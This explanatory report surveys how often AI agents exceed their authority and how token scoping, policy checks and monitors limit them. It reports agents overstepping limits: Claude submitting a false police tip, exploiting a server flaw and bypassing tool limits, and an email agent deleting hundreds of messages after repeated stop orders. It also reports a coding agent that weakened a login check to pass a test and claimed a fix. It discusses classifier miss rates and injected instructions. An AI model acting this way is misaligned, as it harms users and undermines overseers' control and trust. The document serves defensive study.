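The roughly 7,500 runs that followed were scored by fixed rules, not by a model. The checks compared the files before and after each run and searched the record of the agent's commands and tool calls. The table gives the share of runs with at least one violation for the three models that all four products ran.

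| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Codex and Gemini CLI had similar or slightly higher violation rates with models from their own makers, between 13.8% and 16.9%. Most violations in the Claude Code combination with a 27.7% rate were minor, and 14 were critical. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 had 39 critical violations despite a much lower overall rate.

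The same Claude model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to permission policy, describing OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive. However, they had switched off confirmation prompts, and an appendix to the paper lists the settings they used to do so in Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. Nobody was there to approve or refuse an action, so the rates don't show how well approval prompts work. The difference may come from OpenHands' standing instructions, its tools or something else about how it runs a model.

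The advantage also didn't carry over to AuthorizationBench, where a newer version of OpenHands had a violation rate of 18.1%, against 19.7% and 19.6% for the other two harnesses. The earlier study alone is therefore not enough reason for a company to choose OpenHands to limit violations.

The rules also flagged too many runs. Two people re-examined 50 runs, of which the rules had flagged 25. One reviewer upheld 19 of those flags and the other upheld 15, even though both could see which runs the rules had flagged. They found no violations that the rules had missed. The true rates may therefore be lower than the published ones by a quarter or more. Qu and colleagues attribute most of the errors to a faulty rule in one type of scenario.

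### Claude on real websites

Benchmarks use invented services, so an agent that oversteps in one does no damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its models exceeded their authority on real services. Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

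Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the form submission that attracted the most attention. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude used the form to say it recalled someone who matched the description, although the site did not describe a perpetrator.

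The tip went to spam and no investigator received it, but Philadelphia police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and says it will not restore access until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

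Anthropic found these cases by looking for them, some in artificial tasks that no employee would set. They show that a model can exceed its authority on a live system and that its developer may take weeks to notice, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest public collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and community threads. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed them by hand and verified 344 as relevant to companies. In 188 of those, by their account, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

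Cyera has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI Agents are breaking data security, here’s how to fix it* promotes controls that block an agent's tool calls before they run. Halamish and Tokarev recommend similar controls and claim these would have prevented most of the 344 incidents, but don't report testing this.

Halamish and Tokarev count 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed restrictions, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218 rather than their total of 188. They may have put some cases in more than one category, but they do not say so. They also report 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm in the text, but 69 and 10 in the chart.

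Many of the cases in the collection involve an agent that exceeded its authority, but not all do. It also includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a Sears chatbot's customer records that were in a publicly accessible database, which is an ordinary configuration mistake. It lists the Kiro outage but omits Amazon's objections. Other cases rest on a single user's complaint. One user reported that Claude Code, when asked to close a single cryptocurrency position, moved nearly all of the available balance, about $1,446, into another trading account.

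The collection still shows which failures are serious enough for people to report. Nearly half of the damage cases were deletions, mostly by coding agents that had no confirmation step before destructive commands. PocketOS and Replit are the best-known examples. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic events. People notice a missing database, but few would report three unrequested refunds to customers who deserved them. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of violations came from tasks in which the unauthorized action did no direct harm.

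They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended, which is plausible, but growth in the number of agents could also explain it. If companies run ten times as many agents, incidents will rise about tenfold even if each agent is as reliable as before. Press interest in such stories has probably grown as well.

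### The missing denominator

The rate in ordinary work is the share of agents' tasks in which they exceed their authority. Cyera's collection includes only some of the cases in which agents overstepped, and it doesn't count the total number of tasks agents carried out. Benchmarks provide both counts, but only for tasks that researchers designed to tempt an agent to overstep.

Let q be the share of ordinary tasks that contain a temptation like those in AuthorizationBench, v the violation rate in those tasks and u the rate in all the others. The overall rate is

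R = qv + (1 − q)u.

AuthorizationBench estimates v at 19.2%, but nobody has published an estimate of q. If one task in a hundred contains such a temptation and agents never overstep in the rest, R is 0.19%. If one task in ten does, R is 1.9%. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day would have about 19 violations a day in the first case and 192 in the second. The true figure could be higher than either, since u is unlikely to be exactly zero.

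Published rates vary widely for the same reason. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of coding tasks across 10,000 runs. The match with AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is a coincidence, because *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to bring the behaviour out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which web agents broke a written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed. At the other extreme, OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 0.2% of runs. These figures are useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, but averaging them would not give a meaningful overall rate.

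Monitoring by AI developers comes closer to giving a true rate, because it counts incidents as a share of completions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring detected the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%.

A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds for one task. If a task takes 200 completions and the true rate is just under 0.01%, up to 2% of tasks could contain a circumvention. The measured rate includes only the circumventions that monitoring detects. It would also exclude actions such as the three unrequested refunds, which exceeded the user's wishes but did not circumvent a restriction.

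*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that the incident reports it examines also omit how many out-of-scope attempts came before the one that succeeded, and how many were blocked by a control. Without those numbers, a month with no reported incidents could mean either that an agent stayed within its authority or that a control repeatedly stopped it.

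Companies that run agents can already see from their logs how many tasks an agent carried out, which tool calls it proposed and which ones a control refused, but not what the user wanted. To estimate how often an agent exceeds its authority, a company could draw a random sample of finished tasks, including those nobody complained about, and ask the people who requested them whether the agent did anything they didn't want. This would cost far less than building a benchmark. If a sample of 1,000 tasks contained no violations, the true rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

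### Unclear instructions or faulty agents?

Agents take some unwanted steps because the request never stated its limits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this by running three coding agents on 128 requests, first as worded and then with a statement of what the agent was allowed to change. With the original wording, Claude Code ended 13 tasks with changes outside the user's intended scope, Codex 54 and Qwen Code 24. With the statement, no agent made such changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

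Qu and colleagues' results are mixed on whether better instructions would prevent violations. In a pilot with 76 pairs of scenarios, they removed a paragraph that set out what the user consented to. Claude Code's violation rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. But in the full benchmark, where the files, distractions and wording also varied, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without a stated limit and 11.8% with one, a gap small enough that chance could easily explain it.

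The two studies may disagree because their statements covered different things. An agent has little to infer when a sentence names the files it may change, but a general warning in a cluttered request is easy to miss. *Explicit authorization scope* contrasts its result with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who clarified only the terms for the agent's environment. In that experiment, agents still acted on the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed something.

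*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes between two errors. An agent acts on the wrong target if, for example, it deletes a different branch of code from the one the user meant. It overreaches if it uses a broader or more destructive command than the task needs, even on the right branch. A vague request can excuse the wrong target, particularly if two branches have similar names, but it is a much weaker excuse for a needlessly destructive command. The benchmark also records whether the agent asked a question that the user could have answered, because an agent that cannot tell two branches apart can ask instead of guessing.

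Some violations are hard to blame on the user. In one of Qu and colleagues' runs, the request specified what was off limits and the folder contained a file marked "do not delete". OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted that file along with old database code the company needed for compliance. In another run, a user asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass. According to the agent, the test was failing because a login check rejected everyone. The agent rewrote the check to admit everyone and reported that the problem was fixed.

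The false police tip had both causes. Claude's instructions forbade it to buy anything, sign in to or open an account, give personal details or send anything destructive. But Anthropic concedes that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", and a sentence about forms might have prevented the tip. Still, no reasonable reading of the instructions would have permitted Claude to invent a witness statement to the police, and an employer would not expect to have to forbid that.

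Comparing agents also provides evidence that does not depend on judging individual cases. AuthorizationBench gave every agent the same 286 instructions, so unclear wording cannot explain why GLM 5.3 overstepped 1.5 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness, which is the software around the model, also mattered, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 13.5% in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Vague requests create the opportunity to overstep, but how often agents do so depends on the model and the harness.

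Neither AuthorizationBench nor Qu and colleagues compared agents with human assistants, who also misread vague requests and sometimes do more than their manager wanted. If human assistants overstepped in 15% of the same tasks, a rate of 19% for agents would be unremarkable, but it would indicate a serious defect if humans did so in only 2%.

Whether the refund agent exceeded its authority depends largely on what the clerk wrote. If she told it to "deal with these complaints", she set no clear limits, and issuing a $180 refund for a double charge is a fair reading of her request. If she told it to suggest which customers should get a refund, it had no good reason to pay anyone.

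## Can authority be narrowed to the task and stay narrow along the chain?

The clerk may ask only for a list of suggested refunds, but the refund agent's token still lets it pay any customer, today or next month. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need. The alternative is a token that allows only what a single task requires and expires soon afterwards. An outsider who misleads the agent then cannot make it misuse credentials it doesn't have.

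Microsoft's July 2026 guidance combines the two. The agent keeps one permanent identity, so the company can monitor it and shut it down, but that identity has very few rights. When a task needs more, the company grants them for that task and withdraws them automatically when it ends. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. It also recommends that every service along the chain check the agent's rights again on each call, instead of assuming the previous system did so.

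### Consent, scope and expiry

OAuth can already limit an agent's authority to some extent. When an employee connects an agent to a service, a consent screen lists the scopes the agent requests. If she agrees, the authorization server issues the agent a token with those scopes and an expiry time.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. On the bank's consent screen, the user can only grant or refuse permission to make transfers. If the user grants it, the agent can send any amount to anyone.

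Token expiry times are not tied to the task either. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may outlast the task or expire halfway through it. An agent may also have a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens without asking the user again. So a company that limits access tokens to ten minutes may still be giving the agent months of access.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an OAuth extension published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a token specify finer limits, such as an amount and a recipient. The service that receives the token must be able to read and enforce those limits.

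### Trading one token for another

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program exchange a token it holds for a new one. The refund agent sends its token to the authorization server and requests one for the payments system. The new token can name both the clerk, whose authority it carries, and the agent acting for her. The payments system can then apply the clerk's $500 limit, as the intersection rule requires, and record that an agent made the request.

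The standard also covers impersonation, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes. A token issued that way names only the user, so the log doesn't show that an agent acted, just as when an agent uses the user's own login.

A token exchange is a natural point for attenuation, which means narrowing authority each time it is passed on. But according to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), RFC 8693 only partly supports this. A company that wants authority to narrow at every hop needs its own rule that the authorization server must refuse to issue any token broader than the one being exchanged.

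### What MCP requires

Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP request can pass through several systems and companies. The rules in the current specification mostly concern where a token may be used.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and a server that runs on the user's own machine takes its credentials from that machine instead. When a remote server does support authorization, the main requirements are:

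- The client must name the server it wants a token for, both when it asks for the user's consent and when it collects the token.
- The server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it, and must reject any other token.
- A server that calls a further service must use a separate token for that service. It must not pass on the token it received from the client.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why token passthrough, in which an MCP server passes the client's token on to a further service, is banned. The further service's log may attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident hard to investigate. Clients may also bypass controls that the MCP server should apply, such as request limits. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. Stack Overflow's *is that allowed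 authentication and authorization in model context protocol* (2026) describes a replacement, in which the authorization server creates a new token that names the client, the MCP server and the resource, so that the further service can check all three.

These rules tie a token to its recipient but not to its holder. MCP uses bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends, but does not require, short-lived tokens to limit the damage. Other OAuth extensions, such as DPoP (RFC 9449), link a token to a secret key that only the rightful holder has.

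An agent's authority can also grow during a task. If a token is too narrow for a call, the server refuses the call and lists the scopes the call needs. The client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. If one server offers customer records, refunds and email, an agent that needs each in turn ends up with a token for all three, even if it finished with the records an hour ago. The specification does this so that the agent keeps permissions it still needs, but the procedure only adds scopes. *CreepScope* (2026) draws a general distinction between authorizing each call correctly and keeping to least privilege over a whole task.

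Many public servers fall well short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in that study had at least one authentication flaw.

### An $80 refund over three hops

Suppose the company has charged Ms Reed $80 too much. The clerk asks a main agent to work through the complaints. It hands Ms Reed's case to a refund agent, which calls an MCP server in front of the payments system. The authorization server issues a narrower token at each hop:

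| Hop | The token allows | Valid for | Most it could pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk to main agent | reading complaints and all customer records; refunds to any customer, up to $500 each | one hour | $180,000 |
| Main agent to refund agent | reading Ms Reed's record; refunds to her, up to $80 each | 30 minutes | $14,400 |
| Refund agent to payments server | one refund to Ms Reed, up to $80 | ten minutes | $80 |

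The last column assumes six refunds a minute and no other limits.

Someone who stole the main agent's token could read every customer's record for an hour and send refunds to an accomplice. A misled main agent could do the same. A thief with the refund agent's token could read one record and pay Ms Reed repeatedly, which would benefit only her or someone with access to her account. A misled refund agent could pay her $80 when she was owed $20. A thief who found the last token in the payments server's logs could trigger at most one refund, which the agent was probably about to make.

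A token can specify a limit of one refund, but to enforce it, the payments server has to record which tokens it has already accepted. The authorization server also has to count the tokens it issues, or the refund agent could keep trading its own token for new single-use ones. The payments server holds a separate token for the payments company, as MCP requires. If that token covers every refund, the authority becomes broad again, and the server has to enforce the $80 limit itself. A checkpoint like Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate could do this if the company set a new ceiling for each task.

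The main weakness is at the start of the chain, because the agent with the broadest token also reads strangers' emails. A misleading complaint could lead it to request a $500 refund token for an accomplice. The authorization server would issue the token, because $500 is within the main agent's own limit and attenuation guarantees only that a token is no broader than the one before it.

The company would do better to narrow the first token. The clerk could select Ms Reed's complaint, and ordinary code could look up the disputed charge and set the limits before any model read her email. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does something similar for coding agents. Its software uses a prediction of what the task will need to cap authority before the agent has seen any project files or tool output. Sub-agents can receive only authority that falls within that cap.

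### Authority drift

Surapani and colleagues call it "authority drift" when nobody narrows authority in this way. By the time a call reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one the user granted.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes this to a finance agent without mentioning that the task is read-only. The finance agent has a valid payment credential and makes the payment. Every access token worked as designed, but the read-only limit existed only in the user's instruction and was lost when the first agent summarised the task for the finance agent.

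The authority an agent should have can also change during a task. A call that was appropriate as the first step may no longer be appropriate as the fiftieth, for instance if the user has since changed her instructions.

The survey finds that recent proposals broadly agree that systems should record the whole chain, narrow the authority at each hop, tie it to a task and leave evidence for auditors. It calls this a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Nobody has yet worked out how to write down a task's limits so that a machine can enforce them and a user can understand them. The survey is a narrative review of 89 sources, so it can't show how often authority drifts in practice.

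Narrow tokens also don't limit the authority an agent acquires during a task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* examines permitted calls that return a new resource or account the original grant did not cover. The PocketOS agent acquired authority more simply, by finding a powerful token in a file.

### What common tools leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and examine what the surrounding system would still prevent. They set eight requirements, including that authority can only narrow at each hop, that a thief cannot use a stolen token, that a company can revoke authority quickly, and that software outside the model makes every authorization decision.

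By default, the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements, based on a test of LangGraph and an inspection of the other two frameworks' code. The MCP specification meets some of them, mostly in part, but has no rule that narrows authority from one agent to the next. None of nine existing standards covers all eight either. Some token formats, such as macaroons and Biscuit, let a holder narrow a token's authority but never widen it, and some standards tie a token to its holder. No standard combines these two features for agents that delegate to other agents.

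The individual ratings are judgments, and some are doubtful. The paper's two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit. Both tables give MCP full marks for short-lived tokens, although the specification only recommends them. The overall finding is better supported, because Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools, issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it held a broad bearer token. The gap follows from the set-up, since the bearer token covered everything and the broker's token covered only the task. But it illustrates why narrow tokens matter more as a company connects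 more systems, since only a broad token's reach grows with each connection.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. But the researchers did not test the broker with a live model, and their company, VotalAI, sells a related product. The paper also reports that the broker blocked a confused deputy attack. The broker could block it only because the attack exceeded the agent's grant.

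### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, work out the attenuation rule in more detail. DelegateGuard is a monitor that checks every action an agent proposes. It represents a grant as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, L is the set of data labels it may handle (such as "customer record"), O is the set of operations, S is the set of destinations, d is how many more times the holder may delegate, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

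An agent can pass authority to another only if the new purpose falls within the old one and

L_new ⊆ L_old, O_new ⊆ O_old, S_new ⊆ S_old, d_new < d_old.

Revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it. This matters when a worker agent resumes a task that the user has cancelled. The prototype leaves out expiry times, and a grant has no field for an amount of money. It could therefore limit the refund agent to Ms Reed's data, but not to $80 or ten minutes.

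The tests cover five office workflows, including handling email, summarising a contract and reviewing code. The researchers hid instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. Any correct version of its rules would do the same, because each action used a forbidden destination, a broader grant or revoked authority.

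In longer conversations with the Qwen model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in nine with DelegateGuard. The monitor did not stop any of the 45 harmless runs from finishing. A further test with scripted agents compared it with simpler controls:

| Control | Attacked runs that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
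| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |

A fixed list of destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard, so the reduction comes from limiting where data can go, not from DelegateGuard's more elaborate rules about delegation. Those rules did block ten other cases that the fixed list permitted, in which an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

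DelegateGuard also depends on someone writing a sensible first grant. When the researchers added one outside address to that grant, as an administrator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

### Why an allowed destination can still leak

All nine leaks in the longer conversations came from code review. The agent's job there was to post comments that outsiders could read, and it put confidential details of a security flaw in them. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks.

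A monitor might base its decision on the agent, the purpose, the operation, the data labels, the destination and the state of the grant, but not on the message's content or length. If the text of a harmless comment that the monitor permits is replaced with a secret and everything else stays the same, the monitor receives the same inputs. It must therefore permit the new comment too, and an outsider reads the secret. This holds for any model and any version of the software.

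"Everything else the same" includes the data labels, and that assumption may not hold. The refund agent is allowed to email Ms Reed. If it put another customer's record in the message, trustworthy labels would change with the content and the monitor could block the email. In the researchers' attack tests, however, the agent declares its own labels and can leave one out. Data-flow tracking, which attaches labels automatically, addresses that problem. It would not have helped in code review, because the agent there had permission to use the confidential material when writing a public comment.

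The proof does not rule out controls that examine the message. The filter in the table is one, but it blocked four out of five legitimate tasks. A standard refund message is often better, because an agent that can fill in only the amount and the date can disclose very little else.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Somebody has to decide what each task needs, and few clerks could write a DelegateGuard policy. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate it from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. MiniScope works as follows:

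1. It lists which tool calls each scope allows, and treats a scope that allows more calls as more sensitive.
2. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. An optimisation program finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan.
4. If the user has not already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks her to approve them.
5. It checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the credentials itself, so the agent never holds them.

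The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added between 1% and 7% to the running time (the abstract puts the upper figure at 6%). When they had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models achieved 70% to 83% optimality and open ones 20% to 34%. The researchers also used the calculation to find six existing connectors with more permissions than they needed.

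MiniScope offers no protection within a scope that the user has granted. If the payments system has only one scope for issuing refunds, an agent granted that scope for Ms Reed's refund can be misled into refunding anyone.

### Are scopes too coarse?

The permissions available to an agent are often broader than its task requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. An agent that only needs to list a user's Google Analytics accounts, a single operation, must accept a scope that allows at least 73 operations.

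Sometimes no single grant is the smallest that covers a task. To read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something, while the other allows 565, of which 61 do. Neither contains the other, so the safer choice depends on whether the company worries more about disclosure or about damage. Xu found no unique smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's. The tasks were generated from the tables, so the rates in real work may differ. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

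Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes from vendors can never be enough, because the right limit may depend on a value that nobody knows in advance. Their example is a request to pay an amount from one bank account equal to a quarter of the balance in another. Rich Authorization Requests could carry the final figure, but in their view each call would then need its own approval.

The PAuth system derives permission from the task. Each service receives the user's request and uses a language model to translate it, once, into the call it should expect. For Ms Reed, the payments service would expect a refund equal to what she paid minus what she owed. The records system would sign those two figures so that the agent could not alter them. The payments service would then accept a refund of $80 but ask the user about one of $81. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked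 all 634 altered calls.

PAuth assumes that the request is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully, and that every service can run a language model that translates it correctly. If a clerk writes "deal with these complaints", the payments service cannot calculate which payments to allow. PAuth is therefore most promising for precise, repetitive work, such as paying invoices that match an order.

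### When needs emerge during the task

An agent handling a complaint often can't list the permissions it will need before reading it. It can request them step by step, as MCP suggests. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of calls to Google services, in which the agent took the narrowest available scope at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the agent ended with a smallest possible grant for the whole sequence, so requesting permissions step by step rarely gave it extra authority.

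Xu's simulation assumes that the agent requests only what its real task requires. But by the time an agent asks for more authority, it may have read an outsider's instructions and may be asking because of them. This is a good reason to combine step-by-step requests with a ceiling fixed at the start. For Ms Reed's complaint, the agent could request her order history or an $80 refund when it needed them, but a request for another customer's record would go to the clerk.

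Each such request may interrupt somebody. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. An employee who makes 40 requests a day would therefore see 7 to 24 prompts. People who see that many tend to approve without reading or to choose "remember my approval", which turns a task token back into a standing one.

Surapani and colleagues suggest matching each check to the risk of the action. An agent would read low-risk data with a narrow token and no prompt, the receiving service would check medium-risk actions automatically, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The clerk would then see one prompt for Ms Reed's refund, showing the amount and recipient. This seems the most practical answer to repeated consent requests, though someone must still classify every action by risk.

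### Standards and drafts

Most of the parts a company needs for the three-hop refund are finished IETF standards, including token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP. OAuth 2.1, which MCP relies on, is still a draft. The July MCP specification cites the draft's thirteenth version, and Dantuluri and Sundi cite the fifteenth in late August. MCP's preferred way for clients to identify themselves is also a draft. Another draft, on authentication and authorization for AI agents, treats an agent as a program with delegated authority and is meant to preserve the user's identity along the chain.

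Companies can build on drafts, and many already do by adopting MCP, but they may have to change their software when the drafts change. A more basic obstacle is the lack of a common vocabulary for tasks. A token can carry the limit "one refund to Ms Reed, at most $80", but each service defines its own fields for such details, so a company with twenty services may have to express its limits in twenty ways.

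## Can a harmful call be stopped before it runs?

Even with a narrow token, the refund agent can pay Ms Reed $80 when the company owes her only $20. To prevent that, the company needs to check the call before it runs. It can put the check in the model's instructions, put it in software between the model and the tool, or have a person approve the call.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work through her email. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails. Her screenshot shows that she told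 it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue says that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent's software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's length limit, and that her instruction was lost in the process. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, a blog account by SmarterArticles (2026), quotes the agent as saying afterwards that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This doesn't contradict her explanation, because her question had just put the instruction back into the prompt.

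An instruction in the prompt affects which calls the model is likely to propose, but it has no effect on a call already proposed. The harness sends that call with a valid token, and the mail service carries it out without ever receiving the instruction. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop apparently only added more text for the model to process. A token that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox, no matter how much of the conversation the software dropped.

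Clear instructions still help, because agents make fewer unwanted changes when a request states its limits. But many text-based defences have been less effective in adaptive tests, where attackers adjust to the defence they face.

### A check between the model and the tool

Software can hold each proposed call until it passes a policy check. For Ms Reed's $80 overcharge, the check could work like this:

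1. The model proposes a tool call to refund $400 to Ms Reed.
2. The harness holds the call and sends it to the policy check, along with its arguments (the customer and the amount) and its context. The context includes who is using the agent, which complaint it is working on and how much money is in dispute.
3. The check applies the company's rules. It allows refunds to Ms Reed of up to $80, escalates larger ones within the clerk's $500 limit, and refuses anything above that limit or to another customer.
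4. This call falls in the middle group, so it waits for the clerk's decision. If the check had allowed it, the harness would have attached the token and sent it. If the check had refused it, the model would have received the reason and could have tried something else.

The context has to come from the company's own records, because a misled model could give the disputed amount as $400.

When ordinary code decides whether a call can run, as in Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, nothing in the prompt can change the rules. But code applies only the rules that someone has written, and few companies could write a rule for every command a coding agent might run.

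Claude Code can check actions before they run, partly by using a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing those in the current project go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad call, or the text that tools return, which might contain hidden instructions. It makes a quick decision first and reconsiders more carefully only if that decision was to block. A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do the task, but after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, a person has to step in.

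In Anthropic's tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overreached in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to clean up code, for example, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history.

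Refusing one call may not stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent was staying within the limit.

### Planning without reading the email

Data-flow tracking shows where the text of an outgoing email came from, which a check on amounts and recipients does not. Two of the best-known systems that use it are CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES. Both build on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, so that the one choosing the tool calls doesn't have to read text from strangers.

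CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The model writes a short program for the whole task. For Ms Reed, the program might open her complaint, extract the order number, look up the charges, refund any overcharge and write to the address on her record. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model with no tools reads the complaint and returns the order number.

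An instruction hidden in the complaint might make the second model return the wrong order number, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the complaint. This design might also have saved Yue's inbox. A program written from her original request should have contained no deletions, and the size of her inbox could not have changed the program later.

CaMeL also labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy receives each tool call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call before it runs.

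### Labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the labels more formally for FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If text z combines x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

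readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

FIDES applies two main rules when the agent proposes a call:

- It allows a consequential action, such as a refund, only if the decision rests on trusted data.
- It allows data to leave only if recipients ⊆ readers(data), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

A company can require either rule or both, depending on the tool. Suppose only the clerk and Ms Reed may read Ms Reed's record, and only the clerk and Mr Hale may read his. Only the clerk may then read an email that draws on both records. The second rule therefore stops the agent from sending it to either customer, which is the check the company's policy on customer records needed.

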